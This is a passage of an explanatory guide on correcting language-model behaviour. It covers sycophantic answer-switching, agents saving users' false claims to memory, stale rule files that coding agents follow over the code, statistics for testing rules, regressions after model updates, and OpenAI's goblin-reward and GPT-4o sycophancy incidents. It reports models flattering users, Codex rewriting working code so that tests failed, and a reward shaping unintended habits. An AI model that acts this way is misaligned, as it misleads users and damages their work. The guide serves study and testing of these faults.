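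The rule also explains why DeepSeek did so badly in the experiment by Lachenmaier and colleagues. Its break-even accuracy for "Are you sure?" was about 60%, and it had started at 95%. It corrected most of its mistakes, but it had made so few that it lost more right answers than it gained.

A model also needs enough tokens to reconsider its answer. When Lee limited Qwen3-4B's replies to 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 43.2% when replies could run to 1,024 tokens, and the challenge did not improve accuracy under the shorter limit. Lee tested only four small models on multiple-choice questions, and the result may not apply to every kind of mistake. *Not One Belief* reports that bare challenges did not repair wrong answers to short factual questions at all, perhaps because a model can redo a calculation but can't work out a fact it never learned.

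On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation under most kinds of polite pushback. When it did, it reached the right answer about 85% to 94% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answers without showing any new work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. Counting changed answers would not distinguish recalculating from switching answers without new work.

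Making a model less likely to change its answers tends to prevent good changes as well as bad ones. Lee used activation steering to stop Qwen3-4B from abandoning right answers, which worked, but the share of wrong answers the model corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. Using a system prompt to reduce sycophancy can have a different side effect. *FIGS* (2026) describes a test of eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with a system prompt instructing them to prioritise accuracy. All eight became less sycophantic, but seven were also cold with users significantly more often, a result the paper calls a "paternalism trap".

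### When an agent saves a false claim

A false claim that a model accepts in conversation normally disappears when the conversation ends, but an agent that keeps notes can carry it into later ones. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, call this persistent sycophancy. In one of their examples, a user claims that it is never right to discard belongings and that people with cluttered rooms should catalogue everything instead. The agent saves this as the user's preferred method. In a new conversation, the user asks for a decluttering guide for clients and doesn't mention the method, but the agent writes a guide that tells them to catalogue every item.

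In each of the 1,600 tasks in the PASB benchmark, a user makes a claim during a five-turn conversation. The researchers then delete the conversation but keep whatever the agent saved, and the user asks three neutral questions in a new session. The researchers tested sixteen models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, and had another model judge whether the later answers relied on the claim.

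Hermes-Agent saved the claim in 20.0% to 72.8% of runs, depending on the model, and OpenClaw in 10.1% to 53.9%. Hermes-Agent saved 74% of claims that the user presented as a written note, but only 23% of those presented as a passing opinion. In 38.8% of runs, the saved version gave the claim more authority than the user had, for instance by recording an opinion as a settled fact.

Later answers failed 68.1% of the time when the agent had saved the claim to its notes and 35.6% of the time when it had not. For the newest models, the figures were 40.8% and 16.8%. Saving the claim may not explain the whole difference, since an agent that accepts a claim is probably more likely both to save it and to repeat it later. But the gap was still 28.4 points between runs of the same task, so the notes probably cause much of the harm. The claims may not all have been false, because half of the tasks came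 from an online advice forum, and the researchers took the top comment as the right view.

Mao and colleagues tried several remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. The table shows how often, after two turns of correction, the model's answers failed on questions in the same subject area as the claim.

| What the user did between sessions | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.3% | 37.9% |
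| Took the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| Asked the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| Told the agent to treat every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Retracting the claim is a weak remedy unless the agent also updates its note, because the next session starts from the note and the retraction is lost. Editing the note lowered the overall failure rate by six points, to roughly the level of runs in which the agent had saved nothing. The drop was no larger because MiniMax-M3 had saved the claim in less than a quarter of runs, which left most runs with no note to correct. A strong instruction not to save the claim worked about as well as editing.

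After the agents edited the notes, about three quarters of the saved claims were still there. The agents may have added a correction next to the claim instead of deleting it. A user who asks an agent to delete a note would therefore need to open the notes to confirm that it is gone.

### Memories in the wrong place

Telling an agent to distrust all its notes reduced failures the most, but it could make the agent ignore notes that are true and useful. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both whether models use memories they should ignore and whether they fail to use memories they need. They gave 18 models invented sets of 4 to 16 memories about a user, followed by a question. In 200 cases, some of the memories came from an unrelated part of the user's life, and a good answer would ignore them. In another 200, the memories included the user's beliefs or identity,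 but the question called for an objective answer. In the remaining 100, the model needed the memories to answer well.

The table shows failure rates for four of the models.

| Model | Used unrelated memories | Deferred to the user's beliefs | Failed to use needed memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
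| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100.0% | 4.0% |

Across all 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for leakage between unrelated subjects and more than 97% for sycophancy. The worst leakage came from memories of the user's education, which affected answers to medical questions in 61% of cases.

These rates are much higher than a user should expect in daily life. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search program to find cases that made other models fail, and they counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers failed. If a model fails in 30% of single answers and its failures are independent, it will fail 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, of cases scored this way. The models are also at least a generation old. The half of the PASB tasks that didn't come from the advice forum is hard to call independent evidence, because Mao and colleagues took all of those tasks from PersistBench.

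Using software to filter out memories that did not closely resemble the question cut leakage from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but it raised the failure rate on cases that needed a memory from 20% to 97%. A prompt written by GEPA, with instructions to judge how relevant each memory was and not to treat the user's opinions as facts, balanced these failures better. Without some record of where a memory applies, though, the model has to work this out again for every question.

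### Rules that outlive their reasons

Rule files go out of date when the project changes and nobody updates them. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the rule file specified one convention and the existing code followed another. For instance, a file might specify `print` for messages after the team had moved its code to a logging system. They then had Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, add a feature to each project.

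The agents followed the old file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how agents receive the two sources. The software gives the model the rule file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent.

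To fix this, Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's personal rule file. They instructed the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency in its final reply. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of their choices, stopped rewriting old code and passed the tests in every run.

This fix assumes that the code is right and the file is out of date, but sometimes the code is what needs to change. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or libraries. Existing code already broke 33 of them when they were written. In one case, a team was removing a library called MUI, so it told agents not to import it, but the code still had 132 such imports. An agent told to copy the existing code would keep adding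 more. When a rule describes a change in progress, the file should say that the old code should not be copied.

Ghimire and Damian estimate that only about 2.2% of the file and folder locations named in rule files are wrong. Developers fixed 61% of the locations that went out of date, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. A missing folder is easy to notice, but a rule about how to write code can become obsolete without causing an error.

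People rarely delete old instructions one at a time. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 repositories and found that the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime. Of the instructions that people deleted, 67.2% went in rewrites that removed at least three quarters of a file at once. Outside those rewrites, the chance of someone deleting an instruction halved about every 3.1 commits. At that rate, about 74.5% of instructions would stay permanently.

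Chakrabarti argues that people keep older rules because they have forgotten why the rules are there. If people deleted rules mainly because projects had changed, they would be more likely to delete older ones. Deleting a rule is risky when nobody knows what it prevents, and testing the removal of each rule separately isn't enough, because two rules may prevent the same mistake. Removing either one then seems harmless, but removing both lets the mistake return. Testing every combination of *n* rules would mean testing 2ⁿ subsets, or about 550 billion for the median file in the study, which had 39 rules.

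In an experiment, Chakrabarti had language models maintain prompts for tasks with hidden requirements. Some could attach a comment to each rule explaining why they had added it. Later maintainers could read these comments, but the model doing the task could not. After 51 rounds, prompts with comments had 1.4% more rules than a reference prompt, while prompts without them had 211.3% more. Both met 44.0% of the requirements, so the extra rules did not help. In the real repositories, 0.9% of instructions recorded a reason.

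### Giving reasons, recording scope and reviewing rules

A model that accepts every critique is easy to mislead, so the user should give it a claim it can check, such as "the museum closes on Mondays", which VacationBot can look up. A user who doesn't know the right answer should ask the model to work through the question again, without suggesting an answer, and to keep its first answer if it gets the same result.

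A detailed reason can still be false. Huang and Zhang inserted faulty calculations into Claude Sonnet 4.6's earlier replies. When a user disputed the result, the model defended it more firmly than when the earlier reply had given only the wrong number. A user who asks for the working therefore also has to check it.

The best time for users to record the scope of a correction is when they make it. "Skip the museums on this trip, because the children are small" includes when the preference applies and why it might end. If users are only voicing an opinion, it helps to phrase it as one, because agents save opinions much less often than notes or procedures.

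Stored rules also need an occasional review, starting with any that nobody can explain. In a coding project, the conflicts an agent reports are a good place to look. VacationBot's developer could keep the rule about interests in this form:

> Before planning, ask what the traveller enjoys, unless they have already said. This instruction exists because early plans didn't reflect people's interests. Remove it once the booking form includes a question about interests.

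When the form changes, whoever maintains the prompt can delete the rule without having to guess what it was for.

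## Testing whether a correction works

VacationBot's rule about interests now includes a reason and an exception, but its developer doesn't yet know whether the bot follows it. The bot might ask one traveller about interests even if the rule weren't there, then ignore the rule with the next. A small test can help check for both possibilities, and it needs only a chat window and a way to keep count.

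### A procedure

1. Decide what counts as a violation. For VacationBot, it is an itinerary written before the bot knows what the traveller enjoys.
2. Write about 20 requests to which the rule applies. Vary the destination and wording, and leave out the request that led to the complaint.
3. Write another ten to which the rule does not apply, such as one from a traveller who has already listed their interests and one that only asks about visas.
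4. Send every request without the rule, each in a new conversation with memory turned off, and count the violations.
5. Add the rule, change nothing else, and send the same requests again.
6. Repeat the requests a few times.
7. Compare the two sets of replies for other changes, such as length, accuracy and tone.
8. Keep the requests, and run them again when the model or the prompt changes.

Anthropic points out that two engineers can read the same specification and expect different behaviour in unusual cases, and that writing tests resolves the ambiguity. If VacationBot offers a rough plan and asks about interests in the same message, the developer has to decide whether that breaks the rule, preferably before seeing any results. An LLM judge can count the violations if it is asked only whether each reply breaks the rule, not which reply is better.

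Some requests should stay unused until the end, because a request that the developer has used to reword the rule no longer tests it on a new case. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes a tool for building a test set while revising a prompt. In its user study, the researchers set aside 20 questions and compared the model's answers under the default instructions and under each participant's final version. The tool's users changed 4.25 outcomes on average, compared with 3.25 for people using a simpler interface, but the difference could be due to chance. Four people with the simpler interface changed no outcomes, so rewriting a prompt can leave a model's behaviour unchanged.

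### How many conversations are enough

Suppose VacationBot breaks the rule at a true rate *r*, and each conversation is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no violations in *n* conversations is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest rate that a clean result leaves reasonably plausible:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than about 30 conversations, this is close to 3/*n*.

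| Conversations, all without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

So after 20 clean conversations, the rule could still be failing for one traveller in seven.

The usual error bars on test scores are misleading here. They depend on the standard error √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed rate in *n* tests. This is zero whenever *p* is 0% or 100%, so three conversations without a failure would appear to prove that the rule never fails. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) also found problems in less extreme cases. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which common statistics software can calculate.

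If VacationBot breaks the rule in 12 of 20 conversations before the change and 4 of 20 after it, the Wilson intervals are 39–78% and 8–42%. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives about a 2% chance of a difference at least this large if the change had no effect. The change probably helped, although the bot may still break the rule fairly often. Rarer faults need more test conversations, because a difference as large as 4 violations in 20 versus 1 in 20 would appear about a third of the time even if the change had no effect.

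These calculations need a different request for each reply. Sending four requests five times each gives 20 replies, but if the bot always mishandles one of the four, the five failures have a single cause. Repeating a request measures how consistently the bot handles it, but new requests are needed to test how widely the rule works.

### A report of no repeated mistakes

A clean record from real work can be much weaker evidence than it seems. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty, 2026) describes coding agents working on a platform of more than 35 services. When a reviewer's comment revealed a mistake that could plausibly happen again, an engineer added a rule to a shared instruction file. The agents also went through a checklist before submitting code. Over about four weeks, the file grew from 5 to 18 rules.

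The report tracks nine kinds of mistake, such as writing log messages in a form that other tools can't search properly. It counts no recurrences in 74 "session-exposures" after the rules were in place, which it describes as a measured 0% recurrence rate.

If the 74 exposures were independent, the 95% upper bound on the recurrence rate would be about 4%. But that figure pools nine rules, each with only six to ten exposures. For a rule with eight exposures, the upper bound is about 31%. One unreliable rule could easily go unnoticed, since a rule that fails a fifth of the time has a 17% chance of showing no failures in eight exposures.

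The exposures weren't independent either. The project had 11 recorded sessions, and each mistake's count is the number of sessions left after its rule was added, so a rule from the third session has eight exposures. A late session therefore counts nine times, once for each mistake. Only ten sessions came after the first rules, and ten clean trials give an upper bound of 26%.

Many of these sessions may not have given the agent a chance to make the mistake. Only four of the 11 were mainly for writing code. In the others, the agents reviewed code, investigated incidents or did maintenance. If a rule had only four opportunities to fail, the upper bound is 53%.

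Even a much longer clean record wouldn't show that the rules were responsible, because the project had no control group. Suppose an agent without the rule makes a certain mistake in 10% of sessions. It would still avoid the mistake for eight sessions in a row 43% of the time (0.9⁸). People also write a rule just after a mistake, and a rare mistake usually won't recur for a while, with or without a rule.

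Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty acknowledge most of these limits and propose comparing agents with and without the rules on the same tasks. The tasks should also give the agents opportunities to make the mistakes the rules are meant to prevent. For example, every task used to test the rule about log messages should require the agent to write one.

### Whether a correction works every time

A user can't tell from an average success rate how often they will have to repeat a correction. If VacationBot follows the rule 80% of the time, a traveller who plans three trips has a 99% chance (1 − 0.2³) of seeing it work at least once, which researchers call pass@3. The chance that it works all three times, called pass^3, is 51% (0.8³). Pass^3 should matter more to a user who is tired of repeating a correction.

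In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's repairs last by checking whether it succeeded repeatedly. In their method, an agent that fails a task reviews its attempt and writes up to 24 short examples of better behaviour. Software then trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on those examples and loads it when the agent retries that task or attempts a similar one.

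These are self-directed repairs, not user critiques, and they add trained weights instead of prompt text. So we can't use the results to predict how long a written rule will last, but the same measure would work for written rules.

The researchers retested the agent three times on each of 185 tasks it had previously failed, allowing up to two attempts each time. The base agent had the same number of attempts but no adapters. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

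| Result | Base agent | Agent with adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at the first encounter | 42 of 185 | 52 of 185 |
| Also solved at the second | 22 (52.4% of the 42) | 40 (76.9% of the 52) |
| Solved at all three | 18 (42.9% of the 42) | 35 (67.3% of the 52) |

The 67.3% applies only to mistakes that the agent had repaired once. Of all 185 mistakes, it corrected 18.9% at every encounter, compared with 9.7% for the base agent. A control matters because even the base agent, which kept no lesson from one encounter to the next, sustained 42.9% of its first successes through the third encounter. Some of the tasks were probably fairly easy.

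The benefit varied by type of task. On questions that required research, 20 of 28 repairs held through the third encounter, compared with 7 of 22 for the base agent. On tasks in a computer terminal, the rates were nearly the same, at 7 of 13 compared with 6 of 12 for the base agent.

The agent was repeating the same tasks, so this tests whether a lesson persists, not whether it carries over to new cases. To test that, Kansal and colleagues trained adapters on easier research questions and used them on 86 harder ones. Accuracy rose from 40.7% to 51.2%, compared with 43% when the base agent was given a second attempt.

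### Checking what else changed

A rule can pass every test of the cases it was written for and still cause problems in other cases. One coding rule in Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty's project required agents to close every resource of a certain type after use. A later rule prohibited them from closing network clients that a shared component manages, although these are resources of the same type. The team noticed the contradiction during a code review and narrowed the first rule. A test that included one of these clients would have exposed the problem earlier. For VacationBot, the ten requests outside the rule's scope test for this kind of problem by showing whether the bot now questions people who have already said what they like.

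Even when a rule applies, following it can make the output worse in other ways. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words. InfoQ (2026) reports that weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Broader tests during an investigation of user complaints found a 3% drop in quality for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it, and says that it hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. A rule therefore needs testing inside the full prompt that users will get.

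Short replies may also seem less competent. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, gave three models a one-word style instruction, such as "concise" or "polite", and compared each reply with one written without it. A model judged which reply showed more of another quality, such as expertise. It judged the reply written to be concise as more expert in only 25.6% of pairs, where 50% would mean no effect.

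Asking for both qualities didn't solve this. When Llama 3 8B was told to be concise and expert, its replies beat neutral ones on expertise 70.9% of the time, up from 28.1% when it was told only to be concise. But its win rate on conciseness fell from 81.2% to 48.2%, so the original instruction had stopped working. Some qualities were compatible, since asking Qwen3-8B to be efficient as well as polite made it seem more polite. The judge was a small model. GPT-5 mini showed only weak side effects on practical requests, so the problem may be milder in larger models.

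Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, avoided a judge by using formulas to score texts. They asked models to rewrite passages and scored each passage from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. This makes the original text, the text the user wants and the text the model writes into three points, **z**₀, **z**\* and **ẑ**. The distance between the last two is the steering error, which has two parts:

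- Miscalibration is the error along the direction of the requested change, divided by the size of that change.
- Orthogonality is the error at right angles to the requested change, divided by the size of the change the model actually made. This measures side effects.

Suppose a user wants to lower a text's length score from 0.8 to 0.4 without changing anything else. The model lowers it to 0.5, but also lowers the formality score by 0.4. Miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The total change is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so orthogonality is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The text is nearly as short as the user wanted, but its formality changed more than its length.

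Across 2,048 requests, larger models were better at making the right amount of the requested change, but their side effects were hardly smaller. Median orthogonality was 0.718 for Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the Llama models. Its steering error was also higher for unusual combinations, rising from 0.404 when it had to move reading difficulty and formality in the same direction to 0.535 when it had to move them in opposite directions.

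Rewording the request helped little when Chang and colleagues tried several prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. The side effects remained large even when the prompt told the model not to change anything else. The newest models they tested date from 2025. A user who asks a model to leave the rest of a text alone should therefore check whether it did.

### After the model changes

Switching to a new model can undo a correction, and it can also lose useful behaviour that the old model showed without being asked. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *What Prompts Don't Say*, using three tasks, including travel advice. For each task, they collected 20 plausible requirements, such as reminding travellers about visas. Each prompt stated ten of these, and the researchers checked the outputs against all 20.

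The models often met requirements that the prompt left out. In 41.1% of cases, they met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. But this compliance was fragile. Switching between versions of GPT-4o or Llama 3 reduced compliance by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write output that was easy to skim.

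Adding every requirement to the prompt works poorly because models follow each one less often as the list grows. Yang and colleagues suggest testing all the requirements but including in the prompt only those the current model needs. For example, VacationBot's tests can check for a visa reminder even if its prompt doesn't mention visas.

More recent models show the same instability. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, sent 900 test items to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, changing only the model. They counted an item as reliably better or worse if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. These are the results for the 300 items that tested instruction following.

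| Change of model | Average score | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | −2.0 points | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Even when the average rose, about one instruction in twelve became less reliable. Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes failed, so easier instructions would probably change less. The drop from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol almost disappeared when the scorer ignored small differences in format. A person might not notice these differences, but they could break a program that reads the replies.

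Single runs were an unreliable way to measure these changes. When Xu and Wu picked one run per model at random, 175 answers across all their comparisons went from right to wrong, but only 87 of those were reliable regressions. The single runs also missed 115 of the 202 reliable regressions. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a similar result for older open-weight models, where single runs missed 42% of the items that had really changed. If a familiar request suddenly gets a bad reply after an update, the request is worth sending several more times before rewriting the rule.

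Detailed prompts may be especially sensitive to a change of model. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared two prompts for judging search results. When the model changed, the one with a detailed rubric lost more of its earlier successes than the simpler one in nearly all the model families tested. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single warning sign, such as low confidence, that predicted across tasks which cases would get worse, so the safest course is to rerun the whole set.

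According to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), companies have had to replace commercial models about every 12 months. The best time to compare the old and new models is while both are still available. If the new model does worse, the developer should try rewording the prompt before rejecting the model, since the original wording may have suited only the old one.

The developer should also confirm that the software is reaching the new model. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined 180 cases in which open-source projects had switched models, and found that in 14 of them the software hid an error from its users. One app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time once its model was no longer available.

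## When a prompt is not enough and training is needed

Some corrections keep failing however carefully a developer words and tests them. The model may lack a skill that instructions can't supply, or it may have a habit that returns whenever the instruction is missing. Training can fix either problem by changing the model's weights, but it has risks that prompting doesn't.

### Goblins in the weights

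Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company found the cause. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase with GPT-5.4 was even larger, and OpenAI investigated.

Replies from "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select, made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Mentions of goblins were therefore about 78 times as common in Nerdy replies as in other replies. Nerdy's system prompt asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor, but this only partly explained the mentions of goblins.

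The training explained the rest. To teach its models the Nerdy style, OpenAI had given outputs a separate score, or reward, during reinforcement learning. The company compared outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the outputs with creatures received higher Nerdy scores, which nobody had intended.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was in the context. But as mentions of creatures became more common under that prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Such a habit can also spread when developers fine-tune later models on text that earlier models wrote. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related habits.

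OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI therefore added an instruction against mentioning them to the Codex prompt. It also published a command that starts Codex without that instruction.

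That command works because the instruction left the habit in the weights. Suppressing the goblins this way takes an instruction in every session, but later models shouldn't need one if their developers remove the cause. Training can also have unintended effects, though. The reward that created the habit was meant for one personality, and it changed the others too. Unlike a bad instruction, which stops having an effect when someone deletes it, a bad reward can affect a model in settings that nobody thought to check.

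### A temporary fix and a rollback

OpenAI had used a prompt as a temporary fix a year earlier. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. The company changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a rollback that took about 24 hours.

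*A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows that OpenAI replaced an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and avoid flattery. An OpenAI employee initially blamed the system prompt for the flattery, but OpenAI later confirmed that the line about the user's vibe was not the cause and that the new prompt was only a workaround. An instruction can reduce a fault that came from somewhere else, so its success is weak evidence about what caused the fault.

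OpenAI's early assessment was that several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the sycophancy. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. Users who press thumbs-down criticise a reply without explaining why. When a developer trains on millions of these ratings, some users' preference for agreement can affect the replies given to people who never pressed the button.

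In a third case, by contrast, an instruction that had failed later began to work. ChatGPT used to ignore custom instructions not to use em dashes. Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in November 2025 that it would now comply. OpenAI has not explained the earlier failures or said what it changed. The case gives users a reason to keep a failed instruction and try it again after an update. Fixing this fault also never required new weights, since a simple program can find and replace every em dash.

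### Prompting, steering and training compared

These cases had no control group, so they can't show how much better training works than a prompt with the same aim. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) compared training directly with prompting and activation steering. They gave three small open-weight models eleven personalities, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately harmful ones. For each personality, they wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as one about using gentle humour even on serious subjects.

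The training had two stages. In the first, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of questions with the constitution in its system prompt, while the small model answered the same questions without it. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make the small model more likely to give the larger model's answers and less likely to give its own. This trained the small model to reproduce, without the prompt, what the larger model had produced with it. In the second stage, the partly trained model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on these.

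To test how firmly each method had established a personality, Maiya and colleagues added an instruction to drop any role-play and answer naturally. They used eight versions of this instruction with 500 requests each. A separate classifier then predicted from the replies which of eleven personalities the model had been given. Personalities set by a system prompt often disappeared, and the model sounded like a generic assistant again. Steering preserved personalities much better on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B but did poorly on Qwen 2.5 7B. The trained models kept their personalities best on average.

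The second stage of training also helped in another test, where the original model wrote the first reply in its ordinary style and the trained model had to continue when the user said "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score was between 0.66 and 0.84 for models that had completed only the first stage, and between 0.86 and 0.95 for models that had completed both.

Maiya and colleagues then asked a model to choose the more coherent of two replies, given the personality each was meant to show.

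| Model | Trained reply preferred to prompted reply | Trained reply preferred to steered reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.2% | 78.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 94.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.5% | 82.1% |

Training's advantage over prompting was large for two models and close to zero for Gemma, whose prompted replies were less exaggerated. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also written the preferred answers used in training, so it may have favoured replies that resembled its own. The paper concludes that training did little or no damage to the models' general abilities unless the personality was harmful. Its figures mostly support this, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to about 47.5% with both benign personalities tested.

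In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion. They tried to make four models express emotions such as anger, joy and guilt, then tested them with tasks adapted from psychology. Some tasks asked the model to pick its current emotion from a list. Others were open-ended, such as describing a memory or interpreting an ambiguous situation, and GPT-4o labelled the emotion in the reply. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B.

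| Method | Open-ended replies with the right emotion | Right emotion picked from a list | Fluency (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with instructions only | 77.5% | 100% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Prompt with examples | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Steering at two middle layers | 74.5% | 98.6% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Strong steering at every layer | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Fine-tuning on emotional text | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
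| DPO | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 | 3.8 |

Prompting with examples was the best all-round method. Strong steering produced the right emotion more often but ruined the writing. However, steering gave clearly better control over intensity. Raising the strength of the steering vector made an emotion steadily stronger, whereas adding "slightly" or "intensely" to a prompt had very little effect. A user who finds a model too cheerful may therefore have trouble making it a little less cheerful through prompting.

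The results for personality traits were more mixed. Fine-tuned models did well on a multiple-choice questionnaire about extraversion but poorly when they had to respond to a situation or when software analysed their writing style. Steering at a few layers matched or beat the best prompt on those two harder tests.

The two studies reached different conclusions partly because they measured different things. Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured whether a model showed a trait when nothing in the conversation opposed it, and a good prompt was enough for that. Maiya and colleagues measured whether the trait survived an instruction to abandon it. The two teams also trained their models differently. Maiya and colleagues had a teacher model write examples for each personality, while the best fine-tuning run in the other study used everyday sentences rewritten in an emotional tone. Neither study tested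 a model with more than 70 billion weights, and the commercial models of late 2026 follow prompts much better than an 8-billion-weight model from 2024.

Persistence is also not always an advantage. A company may want its bot to stay polite when a user tries to provoke it, but a bot that stays sarcastic after the user asks it to stop is ignoring a correction. Changing a model's tone can also change its other behavior, whichever method someone uses. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues used either prompts or steering to make Llama joyful, attempts to bypass its safety training succeeded more often.

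### What the best possible prompt can do

When a prompt fails in an experiment, a better one might still have worked, so several researchers have asked what the best possible prompt could achieve with a given set of weights. The earlier result that any context has the same effect as some change to the weights doesn't settle this, because there may be many weight changes that no context can imitate.

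*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) begins with a counting argument. Its example is a language with only three words, in which the prompt, the question and the answer are one word each. A complete behaviour assigns an answer to each of the three questions, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 behaviours. There are only three prompts, so with fixed weights, no prompt can produce at least 24 of those behaviours. A longer prompt allows more choices of prompt, but longer questions increase the number of behaviours much faster.

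This shows that some behaviours are unreachable without showing which ones. For that, Petrov and colleagues looked at attention. Each attention layer has several parts called heads, and each head divides its attention among the tokens so that the shares add up to 1. Suppose that, without a prompt, a head gives 60% of its attention to "temples" and 40% to "Tokyo". Adding a prompt in front of those words draws away some share α of the attention. For every word *j* after the prompt,

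new attention to *j* = (1 − α) × old attention to *j*

If the prompt takes half of the attention, "temples" gets 30% and "Tokyo" gets 20%. The ratio is still three to two, and no prompt can make this head attend more to "Tokyo" than to "temples". Fine-tuning can, because it changes the weights that the head uses to compute attention. A prompt of one token changes the head's output from *t* to

*t*′ = α*v* + (1 − α)*t*

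where *v* is a vector that depends on the prompt and not on the words after it. The prompt therefore pushes the output in a fixed direction. A longer prompt allows pushes in more directions.

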